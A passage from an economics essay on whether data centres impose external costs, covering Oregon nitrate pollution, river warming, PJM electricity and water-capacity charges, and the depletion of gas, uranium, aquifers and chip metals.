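Multiplying the lowest volume by the lower concentration gives about 2 tonnes of nitrogen a year, and the highest by the higher gives about 54, assuming that the measurements, like the federal limit, count only the nitrogen in the nitrate. At 200 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare, an ordinary rate for irrigated maize, one of the area's 125-acre crop circles would receive about 10 tonnes, and Madison Ranches, which has more than 20,000 acres, would receive some 1,600. Even if only a tenth of the farm's nitrogen sank past the roots, while all of Amazon's did, the farm would add three times as much to the groundwater as the highest estimate for Amazon. This is consistent with DEQ's view that most of the nitrate comes from irrigated farms and livestock. The residents' own lawyers, in Hagens Berman's *$20.5M Settlement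 Reached with Amazon Data Services, Inc*, call the Port, Lamb Weston, the farms and other defendants "the main polluters".

Most of Amazon's nitrogen was also already in the area, because nearly all the public water systems there pump groundwater. If a data centre takes nitrate out of an aquifer and the same nitrate seeps back in from a farm, the aquifer ends up with as much nitrate as before and slightly less water. Amazon used about 920 million litres of water in the basin in 2024, enough to cover the 562-square-mile management area to a depth of 0.6 millimetres. If the aquifer held only a two-metre depth of water, fifteen years of evaporation at that rate would raise the average nitrate concentration by about half a percent, say from 10 to 10.05 milligrams per litre.

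But averages can hide a serious local effect. A data centre may take its water from one place while the Port spreads the blowdown uphill from somebody's well in another. The complaint traces such routes from named data centres to farms above Pearson's and other wells, but it claims only that Amazon "contributed" to the nitrate in those wells and doesn't estimate how much.

It also describes a harm that Amazon's cooling water could cause even if it contained no nitrate. The Port can store only a limited amount of wastewater, so cooling water that fills its ponds may force it to spread more of the food factories' wastewater in winter. But Amazon's slides suggest that its Oregon sites use water for cooling during only about 7% of the year, on the hottest days. If so, most of the blowdown would reach the Port while crops were growing, though some could still be in the ponds when winter came.

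The same extra milligram also harms some households far more than others. A family whose well has 40 milligrams per litre already drinks bottled water and would still do so at 41, but a family at 9.5 may lose its supply because its well would pass the limit of 10. According to the complaint, 421 wells have between 5 and 10 milligrams. There is a second, higher threshold because household filters remove only part of the nitrate. Pearson's filter cut the level from 46.8 to 16.4, which is still too much to drink. A filter that removed the same share would make water safe only if the well had less than about 28 milligrams.

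The evidence suggests that Amazon caused a small part of the basin's nitrate problem and possibly a large part of the problem at a few wells. Identifying any such wells would require measuring where their nitrate came from.

### Who should pay when one party pollutes and another concentrates?

Suppose that fertiliser alone would leave a well at 8 milligrams of nitrate per litre, and that blowdown from a data centre raises it to 12. The household then has to spend $24,000 on a deeper well, the price a contractor quoted James Suter, one of the residents suing Amazon. The well would be safe without the data centre, and also without the farms, because the data centre would then have no nitrate to concentrate.

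If the cost is divided by who supplied the nitrate, the farms pay all of it. Amazon roughly implies this division when it says in its defence that nitrate is "not an additive we use". But the data centre would then have no reason to avoid an act that cost its neighbour $24,000. If each party is instead charged for the loss that would not have happened without it, the farms and the data centre each owe $24,000, which adds up to twice the actual loss.

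The second answer is right for deciding how to behave. Each party should take the full $24,000 into account, because each can prevent the whole loss by acting differently. The shares of the household's compensation, however, have to add up to $24,000, and an equal split is reasonable if both causes were necessary. If fertiliser alone would have taken the well to 30, the data centre's share should be far smaller, and possibly nothing, unless the blowdown made the water too contaminated for a filter to treat.

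Coase would also ask who could have prevented the harm most cheaply. For winter spreading, that was probably the Port, since more storage or treatment there would have dealt with every customer's wastewater at once. But customers who knew what the Port was doing would share the blame. The judge in the related case let a conspiracy claim proceed against four other companies, according to OPB's *Federal judge clears path for Eastern Oregon nitrate pollution lawsuit* (2026). He found it plausible that they sent the Port high-nitrate wastewater knowing the Port would dispose of it improperly. The complaint against Amazon makes a similar allegation. The farms, which are the largest source of the nitrate, face the least regulation. According to OPB, Congress exempted them from the Clean Water Act's rules in 1977.

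The settlements are a poor guide to each company's share of the pollution. Amazon is paying 40% of the $51.7 million agreed so far, but companies also settle to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial. Before legal fees, Amazon's payment would more than cover a $24,000 well for each of the 634 households whose water is known to be above the limit, which would cost about $15 million in total. That estimate leaves out the untested wells, the towns that have to treat their water, and any illness. OPB's *Oregon farm to pay $6.2 million in settlement over Lower Umatilla Basin* (2026) notes that residents in the related case are also asking for medical monitoring.

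Changing the water source may do more to prevent future harm than dividing up the blame. Amazon is paying for two treatment plants that will switch the Port's supply from groundwater to river water in 2027. If the river water had 0.5 milligrams of nitrate per litre, concentrating it fourfold would raise that to only 2 milligrams per litre.

### Warm water and salmon

Blowdown can be warmer than the river it enters, and warm water harms salmon. The effect depends on the river's flow. The largest daily discharge under Oregon's general permit averages 22 litres a second. A discharge of that size, 15 °C warmer than a stream carrying 200 litres a second, would warm the stream by about 1.5 °C, which could be serious for fish. In the lower Columbia, which carries roughly 3 million litres a second in late summer, the same discharge would raise the temperature by about a ten-thousandth of a degree.

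The Columbia is already too hot for salmon, and Columbia Riverkeeper itself names dams and reservoirs as a major reason (McNealy, 2026, in *Take Action*). Regulators have responded with a temperature plan for the whole river, which the Oregon Department of Environmental Quality draws on when setting limits for individual discharges, including those from Bonneville Dam.

Generating a data centre's electricity can heat a river far more than the data centre's blowdown does. A nuclear plant that turns a third of its heat into electricity must release about 200 megawatts of heat to supply a 100-megawatt data centre. With once-through cooling, nearly all of that heat goes into the river or lake beside the plant, compared with about 1.4 megawatts from the blowdown in the example. Plants with cooling towers release most of their heat into the air instead, and wind farms need no cooling water.

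On the Columbia, the electricity comes largely from dams, and the concern is how their operators run them. Speakers for the Columbia River Inter-Tribal Fish Commission, which represents four tribes with treaty fishing rights, told the Oregon committee that data centres add to demand in summer, when salmon most need cool, plentiful water. Campbell goes further and links data centres' refusal to cut their power use in emergencies to dam operations that killed millions of young salmon in past emergencies. The link is plausible because water sent through turbines to meet peak demand can't be used to help fish past the dam. But neither presentation estimates how many fish have died because of data centres' demand.

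### Building sites, wells in Georgia and chip factories

Builders of a data centre strip the soil from a large area, and rain can wash it into streams, where it clouds the water and smothers the gravel in which fish lay eggs. One project in Quincy planned to disturb 37 acres (15 hectares), according to the permit notice *Columbia Data Center* (Columbia Basin Herald, 2012). A centimetre of rain on that area is 1.5 million litres. Construction permits require builders to control the run-off, for example with silt fences and settling ponds. After construction, roofs and car parks keep sending rainwater and pollutants into streams, according to American Rivers' *Rivers and Data Centers*. Warehouses and shopping centres do the same, so the harm depends more on the site and its drainage than on the computing.

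The best-known complaint about construction comes from Newton County, Georgia. Beverly and Jeff Morris, who live a few hundred metres from a Meta data centre, told reporters in 2025 that their private well had filled with sediment and lost pressure after building work began in 2018. Meta replied that a groundwater study it had commissioned found no adverse effect. Heavy excavation can disturb a nearby well, but wells also silt up with age, so the timing alone doesn't establish the cause. Records of the well from before 2018, or a comparison with similar wells farther away, would be better evidence than the couple's recollection or a study the company paid for. If construction caused the damage, it is a clear external cost, however little water the data centre uses today.

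Power plants and chip factories also produce wastewater. Portland General Electric, a power company, is one of the defendants accused of sending high-nitrate wastewater to the Port of Morrow. Chip factories use acids, solvents and some PFAS, and whether these reach a river depends on the factory's treatment plant and the local permit. Assigning a share of this pollution to AI is harder than assigning a share of blowdown, because one factory may make chips for phones, cars and servers, and may be in a different country from the data centre that uses its chips.

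## Are higher electricity and water bills an external cost?

Suppose a region's power plants sell electricity at 5 cents a kilowatt-hour, and new data centres raise the price to 6 cents. A household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month pays $9 more. This is a price effect, because the owners of the power plants receive the extra $9. The data centres also pay the higher price, which covers the cost of generating their power but not the cost of the pollution.

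Now suppose the utility builds a $100 million substation for a data centre, and the regulator lets it charge all its customers for the work. The substation uses steel, copper and labour to serve one customer, and the others subsidise that customer by helping to pay for it. The subsidy distorts decisions in the same way as an external cost, because the developer may choose a site that is worth less to it than the substation costs. But the regulator can end the subsidy by making the data centre pay for the substation.

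The region might also fail to build enough power plants. If the grid operator has to cut off some neighbourhoods on a hot evening, food spoils, lifts stop and people who rely on air conditioning may fall ill. Nobody else receives a matching gain, so a data centre whose added demand causes the shortage imposes an external cost, unless it has agreed to switch off first or has paid for enough reserve capacity to cover its own demand.

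### What data centres have added to costs in PJM

The strongest evidence that data centres raise bills comes from PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in an area covering 13 states, including Virginia, and Washington, D.C. PJM holds capacity auctions, normally three years ahead, in which it pays power plants to be available when demand is highest. It decides how much to buy from a forecast of demand. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) gives the results:

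| Year beginning in June | Price per megawatt per day | Capacity bought × price |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion |
| 2025 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion |
| 2026 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion |
| 2027 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion |
| 2028 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion |

Joseph Bowring, head of PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that data centres account for $29.4 billion (46%) of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions. Customers do not pay quite all of that, since some suppliers own plants or have contracts that protect them from the auction price.

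In the first seven months of 2026, data centres' effect on the auctions added $10.48 per megawatt-hour to the wholesale cost of power in PJM, or 9% of the total, according to Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026). A household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $9 more a month if its supplier passed on the whole amount. The figure excludes any effect data centres have on energy and transmission prices (Utility Dive, 2026).

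Data centres explain only part of the recent jump in costs. The wholesale cost rose by $37 per megawatt-hour from the same months of 2025, and $24 of that was for energy rather than capacity. In the first half of the year, the largest cause of higher energy prices was a penalty that PJM's system adds when a power line is overloaded. Many of these penalties came during a January storm, and Monitoring Analytics argues that PJM wrongly triggers most of them. Higher fuel prices were the second-largest cause.

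Most of the extra capacity money is a transfer. New plants and upgrades supplied only 525 of the 138,318 megawatts that PJM bought in its latest auction, so nearly all the money goes to plants that already existed and to customers who agree to cut their demand. The $29.4 billion is the total increase in charges, so it includes what data centres pay for their own capacity once they are running.

Some of what customers pay may still be wasted. About $6.2 billion of the charges from the December 2025 auction were due to data centres that did not yet exist, Utility Dive reported in January. If companies never build them, customers will have paid to keep open power plants that nobody needed. In *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake* (2026), Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros of the research firm SemiAnalysis estimate that errors in PJM's model of supply and demand cost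 residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. If they are right, a better model would have saved much of the money without turning away any data centres.

### The risk of blackouts

Even at these prices, PJM is not getting enough capacity. It aims for reserves large enough that supply falls short on no more than one day in ten years. For the year from June 2028, it bought 6,831 megawatts less than that standard requires, leaving reserves of 14.4% instead of 20%. PJM attributed a similar shortfall in the previous auction to the surge in data-centre demand and problems in global supply chains. It says the latest shortfall increases risk but will not necessarily cause blackouts.

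Demand is also growing much faster than supply. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), written by Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues for New Jersey's utility regulator, cites PJM's forecast that summer peak demand will rise from 156 gigawatts in 2026 to 183 by 2030, largely because of data centres.

A blackout costs far more than the electricity people don't receive. If a million households, each using 1.2 kilowatts, lost power for three hours, they would go without 3,600 megawatt-hours, which would cost about $420,000 at PJM's 2026 wholesale cost. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a study of Texas, tests values of $10,000 to $50,000 for each megawatt-hour that customers want but can't get. At those values, the blackout would cost the households $36 million to $180 million.

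Holding prices down can make this risk worse. PJM caps the auction price, and the last two auctions reached the cap. The cap reduces the price effect by limiting how much money moves from households to plant owners. But PJM warns that it can also discourage investment in new plants, which may increase the external cost.

A more direct solution is to have data centres cut their demand before anyone else loses power. PJM's board proposed such a curtailment plan in July, along with a special auction for extra capacity (Howland 2026, *PJM board proposes backstop capacity auction, data center curtailment plans*). If curtailment worked, most of the external cost would disappear even if prices stayed high.

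### How a new customer can lower other people's bills

Much of what people pay for electricity goes towards wires and power plants that cost about the same however much they are used. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 TWh. Each kilowatt-hour has to cover 10 cents of fixed costs and, say, 4 cents of fuel. A data centre then starts buying another 2 TWh. What happens to the price depends on how much new equipment it needs:

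| | Before | Cheap expansion | Costly expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra fixed costs per year | none | $100 million | $300 million |
| Fixed costs per kilowatt-hour | 10.0 cents | 9.2 cents | 10.8 cents |
| Price, including fuel | 14.0 cents | 13.2 cents | 14.8 cents |
| Data centre's payments towards fixed costs | none | $183 million | $217 million |
| Effect on other customers' bills per year | none | $83 million lower | $83 million higher |

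The break-even point is $200 million. Below that, the data centre helps pay for the existing grid, and above it, other customers subsidise the data centre.

Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, find that American data centres lowered residential electricity rates between 2015 and 2024. Comparing states directly could mislead, because companies may choose states where they expect electricity to stay cheap. The researchers therefore use the 1947 plan for the interstate highways, which could not have been influenced by electricity prices in 2015. The length of highway planned for a state helps to predict how many data centres it has, because fibre-optic cables tend to follow highways and data centres tend to follow the cables.

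Using this method, the researchers estimate that 10% more data-centre capacity lowers residential prices by 0.3% to 0.4%. The effect is about half as large for 2019 to 2024. It is close to zero when they compare each state with itself over time without using the highway plan, and zero when they look only at year-to-year changes. The method also assumes that, among states in the same region with similar populations and economies, highways affect electricity prices only through data centres. That may be wrong if states with long highways also have cheap land for power lines and wind farms. Two of the three authors work at the Electric Power Research Institute, which power companies help fund. The study is better evidence that data centres did not raise most households' rates before 2025 than that they lowered them.

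Other work mostly agrees. Researchers at Rutgers University's New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026) found no statistically significant effect on bills across whole utilities. Their two estimates were an extra $0.35 a month and a saving of $2.00. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), by the energy consultancy E3, cites a Georgia Tech working paper that did find a small average increase in a subset of counties after their first data centre arrived.

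### Why the findings differ by region

The national studies and the PJM figures conflict less than they seem to. Watten and colleagues' data end in 2024, while the tenfold rise in PJM's capacity price took effect in June 2025. Their method would also have trouble detecting such a rise, because it compares states with others in the same region. In PJM's latest auction, every zone had the same $325 price, so a household far from any data centre pays as much for each megawatt of capacity as one in Virginia. Comparing the two would show no difference even if data centres had raised both bills by $9 a month.

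How a region sets its prices also matters. Where a regulated utility owns its power plants, customers pay roughly the average cost, as in the example above. In PJM and Texas, wholesale markets set the price of much of the power, so new demand can also raise the price of electricity from existing plants. Berkeley Lab and Brattle's *Retail Electricity Prices* (2026) shows that states where demand grew have historically had lower prices, partly because new supply was relatively cheap, but warns that PJM may be a sign that this is changing. Watten and colleagues share this worry because there are now long waits for gas turbines and transformers.

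In Texas, the effect of data centres on household electricity bills depends heavily on where developers can build power plants. Zhou and colleagues modelled what would happen if companies built all 371 data-centre projects announced there, which would need 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. In their main case, household electricity costs rise by 1.64 cents a kilowatt-hour from May to October, or about $15 a month for a household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours. Higher wholesale prices account for 68% of the increase and new transmission lines for the rest. If developers can build gas plants next to the data centres, the increase falls to 0.92 cents, but people nearby would breathe the exhaust.

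Location matters even more for reliability. Without new power plants or lines, adding 5 gigawatts of data centres in Houston would leave about 35 gigawatt-hours of demand unmet in a season, compared with 18,700 gigawatt-hours if they were added near Childress, a small town in north Texas.

The Texas figures are not a forecast. The increase ranges from 1.28 to 2.26 cents depending on which year's weather the researchers use, and companies may never build many of the projects. But with only a quarter of the announced demand, the wholesale part of the increase is still 60% as large as with all of it.

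### What a large-user tariff can and cannot do

In the Texas model, other customers subsidise data centres through transmission charges. The new lines cost $2.72 billion a year, of which data centres pay $0.82 billion and everyone else pays $1.9 billion. Texas divides these costs according to how much power each customer draws at four summer peaks. A data centre that switched off at those times could avoid most of the charge, even though it needs the lines for the rest of the year. If data centres' demand did not count at all, the household increase would rise from 1.64 to 1.87 cents.

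Some states are writing special tariffs for large users to prevent such subsidies. Suppose a data centre asks for 100 megawatts, and the utility spends $10 million a year on equipment to supply it. American data centres use only about half the capacity they request, so if the utility recovers the $10 million through a charge per kilowatt-hour that assumes full use, the data centre pays only $5 million. A minimum bill based on 80% of the requested capacity raises that to $8 million, and a long contract keeps the data centre paying even if it closes early. According to Watten and colleagues, Kansas, Michigan and Delaware have pursued such commitments. These terms matter because nobody knows how much demand will appear. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, a review from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, describes forecasts of data-centre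 demand as highly divergent.

State tariffs do not determine who pays for the wider network. In July, consumer advocates from five states complained that a Federal Energy Regulatory Commission order had failed to address who pays for network upgrades in PJM (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*).

A tariff also cannot stop new demand from raising the market price. In the Texas model, households would still pay 1.12 cents more if data centres paid for all the new lines. In March 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price rises due to data centres. Bowring told Utility Dive that the companies cannot keep that promise under PJM's current rules, because everyone buys capacity in the same auction. He wants data centres to contract for their own power plants or, failing that, to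 buy capacity under 15-year contracts in a separate auction.

One argument for a separate auction is that it would make data centres bear the cost of their own unreliable forecasts, which is efficient because they know their plans better than anyone else. The other is that it would keep prices lower for existing customers, but that is a question of fairness between households and the owners of old power plants. Howland (2026), in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*, reports that in November Monitoring Analytics and state consumer advocates asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it had taken data centres out of the forecast.

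### Paying for the hottest day

Water bills depend largely on how much a customer uses, but the size of a treatment works depends on how much water it has to deliver on the hottest day. Suppose a data centre takes 1 million gallons (3.8 million litres) a day for cooling on the 60 hottest days of the year and none on the others, while a food factory takes 164,000 gallons every day. Both use about 60 million gallons a year, but the data centre needs six times as much capacity in the pipes, pumps and treatment works.

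This example is typical. In *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, Han and colleagues find that data centres' peak daily water use is often six times their average and sometimes more than ten times. Akinade and colleagues put the ratio for other users at 1.5 to 2.5.

Han and colleagues estimate that American data centres could need 697 to 1,451 million gallons a day of new water capacity through 2030. For comparison, New York City's supply averages about 1,000 million gallons a day. They value the new capacity at $7 billion to $58 billion, or roughly $10 million to $40 million for each million gallons a day.

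A bill based only on volume would fall far short of covering this in most cases. At about $1.50 per 1,000 litres, the average business rate quoted earlier, the data centre in the example would pay $340,000 a year. Its share of the system would cost $10 million to $40 million, or $330,000 to $1.3 million a year over 30 years, even without interest. In the cheapest case, almost nothing would be left for treating and pumping the water. In more expensive cases, the town's other customers would also have to pay for part of the pipe.

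If data centres' water use per unit of computing falls by 10% a year, they would need capacity for only 227 to 604 million gallons a day, worth $2 billion to $24 billion. These sums are not a prediction of what residents will pay, since a town with plenty of spare capacity might not have to build anything.

Few towns' water systems have much to spare, however. In the latest national survey, from 2006, systems serving 10,000 to 50,000 people had an average surplus of 0.84 million gallons a day. A data centre with 100 megawatts of computing equipment and evaporative cooling generally needs 0.5 to 2.5 million gallons a day. Akinade and colleagues calculated that, across ten American sites, evaporation from a single data centre would take up between 0.2% and 134% of the local utility's peak capacity.

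### Newton County and Louisiana

In Newton County, Georgia, where the Morrises complained about their well, a developer requested 6 million gallons of water a day for a new data centre. Han and colleagues say this could use up the county's surplus, and quote a water authority representative as saying, "we just don't have the water". At their unit values, adding that much daily capacity would cost $60 million to $240 million. If the county's roughly 40,000 households paid for it, each would owe $1,500 to $6,000. If the developer paid, the project would not need to raise their bills.

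The authority could also supply the data centre from its existing surplus. Bills might not rise at first, but the county would have less water in reserve for a drought or a large fire, and the next new customer would need an expensive expansion. The smaller reserve would make the water supply less reliable, as it would on the electricity grid. If the data centre has paid only for the water it uses, whoever pays for the expansion would be subsidising it.

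State laws often require large users to pay a proportionate share of the cost of expansions. In Wisconsin, a developer's request for 1.2 million gallons a day led to upgrades that cost the developer more than $100 million. That is over $80 million per million gallons a day, twice the top of Han and colleagues' range, so their national estimate may be too low for some small towns.

In Louisiana, a large technology company has committed up to $400 million to public water infrastructure for its new data centres, and says it will use only "verified surplus water". At Han and colleagues' unit values, $400 million would pay for 10 to 40 million gallons a day, more than the largest single data centres in their paper request. Spending that much could remove the subsidy altogether. But the company may spend less, and a larger water system costs more to run and repair. Local customers could still face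 higher bills if the charges the company pays do not cover those costs, or if it leaves before the equipment wears out.

In Lebanon, Indiana, the state is helping to pay for a water project that will cost more than $1 billion and add 25 million gallons a day. A Meta data centre is due to receive 8 million gallons a day of that in 2031. If the state pays any of Meta's share of the cost, taxpayers are subsidising Meta, even if nobody's water bill goes up. Similarly, Google's neighbours in The Dalles will subsidise Google through the planned reservoir expansion only if the company pays less than the cost of the capacity it needs.

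Money cannot always solve the problem quickly. Officials in one Virginia county expect that expanding a data centre's supply from 2 to 8 million gallons a day would limit the water available for other development until they find a new source, and that can take 20 years. A company can avoid the wait by using dry cooling, but this uses extra electricity on hot afternoons, which shifts the cost of new capacity from the local water system to the regional grid.

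## Is using up a non-renewable resource an external cost?

Gas that a power plant burns for a data centre today can't be burned in 2080, and other buyers can't use copper while it is in a server. Economists often argue that these losses are not external costs, even though they seem to fall on people outside the transaction, because an owner who could sell the resource later will charge for selling it now.

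### How a price can include the future

Suppose a mine sells a unit of metal for $40 and spends $30 extracting it. The other $10 is scarcity rent, the part of the price above extraction cost that reflects the value of keeping the metal for later. If the owner can earn 5% a year on other investments, $10 today will grow to about $16.30 in ten years, so leaving the metal in the ground that long pays only if the owner expects the rent to be higher than $16.30 by then. Today's price rises when many owners expect that and hold metal back, and falls when they expect less and sell more now.

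The American economist Harold Hotelling showed in 1931 that, in a competitive market, this process leads scarcity rent to rise at the rate of interest. If extraction still costs $30, the metal will sell for about $46.30 in ten years. A company that buys the metal today has outbid later buyers, after allowing for interest, so the price it pays already includes their loss.

Real prices have not followed this rule closely. Rob Hart and Daniel Spiro, in a 2011 paper quoted in Giberson's *Hotelling Takedown*, question whether scarcity rent makes up much of the price of oil or coal. Rising extraction costs are one possible reason prices depart from the rule. According to *On the empirical significance of the Hotelling rule* (2009), extraction lowers the quality of what remains, so later units are more expensive to extract. The rent then rises more slowly than the rate of interest and may even fall.

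Rent can be low even when owners take future buyers into account. If owners expect new deposits, better mining methods or cheap substitutes, keeping the resource is worth little and the price should be low. The price is wrong only if something stops owners from considering later buyers.

### When the price leaves something out

If nobody owns the stock, nobody can profit by saving it for later buyers. An owner who might lose it also has less reason to save it. Suppose a mine's owner sees a 10% chance each year that the government will seize the mine. The chance of still owning it after ten years is 35%, so a $16.30 rent then is worth about $3.50 to the owner today, after allowing for both interest and the risk of seizure. The owner will sell now for much less than the metal is worth to later buyers.

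A subsidy can also cause metal to be extracted too early. If extraction costs $30 and today's buyer would pay only $36, the owner would earn a rent of $6 by selling now. The rent from waiting is worth $10, so the owner does better to wait. A $5 subsidy available only this year raises the owner's receipts to $41 and the rent from selling now to $11. The owner then sells, and taxpayers have helped to use up metal that was worth more later.

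Even an owner with secure rights and no subsidy may give the future too little weight. Private investors demand a return that covers their own risks and the tax they pay on it, but neither is a reason for society to care less about later generations. The higher discount rate that results makes a large difference over long periods. At 5.5%, a benefit a century from now is worth less than a tenth of what it is worth at 3%.

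*The Social Cost of Sub-Soil Resource Use* (Huppertz, Weidema and colleagues, 2019) estimates how much this matters by comparing a market rate of 5.5% with a social rate that starts at 3% and declines. In its main case, the rent should be 2.42 times as high as it is. The multiple falls to 1.54 if the market rate also declines over time. The paper adds the whole corrected rent to the market price, which gives copper an external cost of 111% of its price. But buyers already pay the uncorrected rent, so the table subtracts it.

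| Resource | Rent already in the price | Unpaid part, main case | Unpaid part, declining market rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 46% | 65% | 25% |
| Uranium, gallium | 25% | 36% | 14% |
| Natural gas | 15% | 21% | 8% |

Even these percentages are probably too high. The calculation assumes buyers would use just as much at a higher price. It also derives rent from mining companies' gross operating surplus, which includes the return on their machinery. The OECD's *Valuation of natural resources*, a guide for national statisticians, subtracts that return to calculate rent. For uranium and gallium, the 25% is a default that Huppertz and colleagues use where they have no data.

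### What does one generation owe the next?

The philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey thought discounting unjustifiably favored the welfare of people alive now, but Hotelling discounted even when he calculated a resource's value to society, as Franco, Gaspard and Mueller (2019) describe in *Time discounting in Harold Hotelling's approach to natural resource economics*.

Economists who defend "weak sustainability" hold that each generation should pass on at least as much total wealth as it received, in whatever form. On this view, a country may use up a mine if it invests the rent. At a 5% return, investing $10 of rent yields 50 cents a year indefinitely. The view relies on substitution. EJOLT's *Natural resource economics and ‘sustainable’ extraction* (2012) describes the standard assumption that scarcity raises the price until alternatives become profitable.

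"Strong sustainability" holds that other kinds of wealth cannot replace some natural stocks, so each generation has to keep those stocks intact. The case for this is strong for an aquifer that feeds a wetland, since money in an investment fund will not keep the wetland's species alive. It is weaker for copper, because aluminium can replace copper in many uses.

Assumptions about substitution can greatly change the estimated external cost of depletion. Huppertz and colleagues cite one handbook that puts this cost at zero, on the assumption that prices already cover it. Their own method gives at most about €11,000 for a kilogram of gold, after subtracting the rent. Another method they describe gives €2.02 million, over 60 times the gold price they use. That method assumes that people will keep needing gold until they have to extract it from ordinary rock, with today's technology and energy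 from plants, and it does not discount the cost.

On the weak view, whoever receives the rent, usually a mining company or a government, has the duty to reinvest it. A data-centre operator that pays the full price has no further duty. On the strong view, paying the full price is not enough if the operator is using up something irreplaceable.

### Gas and uranium

Gas fields and uranium mines usually have owners or licence-holders, so the price of the fuel includes some scarcity rent. Suppose the gas for a megawatt-hour of electricity costs $25. Using the percentages in the table, the unpaid cost of depletion is $2 to $5. The carbon dioxide from generating that electricity in an efficient gas plant does $20 to $76 of damage, depending on the social cost of carbon, so emissions are the larger external cost.

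The two costs also depend on each other. If people burn little gas in 2080, because of climate policy or cheap solar power, they will lose little from having less of it. A gas field can benefit a country's descendants, but burning the gas also harms them through climate change. Yamaguchi, Agarwala and Atkinson (2025) point out in *Non-renewable natural capital and the social cost of carbon in wealth accounting* that the usual valuations of fossil-fuel reserves leave out this damage, and they include the social cost of carbon when valuing depletion.

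Because nuclear reactors emit no carbon dioxide while running, depletion makes up a larger share of their external cost. Most uranium goes to reactors, so using it now mainly affects people who will want nuclear power later. Uranium mines also leave radioactive waste, but that harm is pollution and would be the same if uranium were unlimited.

### Aquifers that everyone can pump

Aquifers that refill slowly are the clearest case of depletion as an external cost. In many places, anyone who owns land above an aquifer can drill a well and pay only for the drilling and pumping.

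Suppose 20 farms share an aquifer, and 1,000 litres of its water are worth $1 this year but will be worth $2 in next year's drought. A single owner of the aquifer would save the water. But a farmer who shares it and saves 1,000 litres may get back only a twentieth, worth 10 cents, because the neighbours can pump the rest. So each farmer pumps now, even though they would all be better off if everyone waited.

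A data centre that joins them does the same kind of harm. If it consumes 3.8 million litres a day from an aquifer of 100 square kilometres, in which water fills 15% of the volume, it lowers the water table by about 9 centimetres a year on average, assuming the aquifer doesn't refill. The drop is greater near the data centre's own well. If the other users pump 20 billion litres a year, raising it the extra 9 centimetres costs them only about $800 a year in electricity. But they pay this every year until the aquifer refills, and each further year of the data centre's pumping adds another $800 to their annual cost.

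Dry wells can cost much more. A household that needs a new $24,000 well a year early loses about $1,200 at 5% interest, so 100 such households lose about $120,000. Some aquifers also contain layers of clay that compact as the water drains, which permanently reduces how much water the aquifer can hold.

The external cost depends on the law as well as the geology. Without a limit on pumping, the water itself is free. If an authority limits total pumping and lets users trade their shares, a data centre has to buy water from someone who gives it up, so the price includes scarcity rent.

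### Copper, gallium and other metals in AI hardware

*From FLOPs to Footprints* (Falk, Kluge Corrêa and colleagues, 2025) has the best data on the metals in an AI chip. It uses measurements from a dismantled Nvidia A100, a graphics card that many companies bought to train AI models. The researchers ground up the card's parts, dissolved samples in acid and identified 32 elements. The card contained 1,374 grams of copper, mostly in the heat sink that draws heat away from the chip, but only 0.55 grams of silver and 0.04 grams of gold.

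At the prices Huppertz and colleagues use, the metals are worth about €13 in 2017 euros, including €5.40 for copper and €4.20 for 0.2 grams of palladium. Using the main-case percentages, the unpaid cost of depleting them is at most about €6. Metal prices have risen since 2017, but even at three times the prices used here, the cost would be under €20.

This is tiny compared with the damage from the card's electricity use. An A100 running at its maximum of 400 watts for three years uses 10.5 megawatt-hours, and the emissions from generating that electricity do about $1,000 of damage at Muller's national average. Making the card emits 123 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent, according to *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production* (Morand, Névéol and Ligozat, 2026). At $190 a tonne, that adds $23.

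The quantities of metal are also small on a world scale. Morand and colleagues report that Nvidia sold more than a million AI cards in each quarter of 2025. If each contained as much copper as an A100, 4 million cards would need 5,500 tonnes, less than 0.03% of the more than 20 million tonnes that the world's mines produce each year. The true total for AI is higher, because cables, transformers and cooling equipment also contain copper. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) attributes 0.307 kilograms of copper to ten training runs of small Portuguese-language models, and notes that such figures also omit metal lost in mining and manufacturing.

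Gallium is not among the 32 elements, although one of the tests could detect it. It may still be elsewhere in a data centre, since some power-supply and optical parts contain it. Most gallium is a by-product of refining aluminium ore, so a shortage is more likely to come from too few refineries or from export restrictions than from mines running out. The higher price buyers pay in such a shortage is a price effect, at least where the market is competitive.

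Mining pollution may be a larger external cost than depletion. Rain and air turn the sulphur minerals in copper mines' waste into acid, which can carry heavy metals into streams. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, lists this acid drainage and radioactive contamination among the effects of copper mining. At a typical ore grade of 0.6%, the copper in one A100 comes from about 230 kilograms of ore, nearly all of which ends up as waste. Aczel and colleagues add that the harm from mining often falls on poorer countries and places with weak oversight, where companies are least likely to pay for it.

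Falk and colleagues calculate that training GPT-4 required the extraction and eventual disposal of about 7 tonnes of toxic materials. About 99% of this is copper, which they classify as toxic because of the hazards of mining and processing it. The 7 tonnes are the metal contained in 5,029 cards, not the amount released into soil or water. The calculation assumes that each card lasts one year. If each lasted three years, training would take 1,676 cards and about 2.3 tonnes of these materials.

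A copper heat sink is worth recycling, and the metal can be used again, so disposal need not mean losing it. Recyclers have less reason to recover other metals present in fractions of a gram. Aczel and colleagues report that AI infrastructure could produce up to 2.5 million tonnes of electronic waste a year by 2030. If workers burn or dissolve this waste without protection, the people nearby bear a cost that the price of the hardware does not include.

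### What "antimony equivalent" measures

Life-cycle studies, which add up a product's effects from mining to disposal, often report depletion in kilograms of antimony equivalent. Antimony is a fairly scarce metal that serves as the unit of comparison. In the usual formula, a kilogram of another metal scores:

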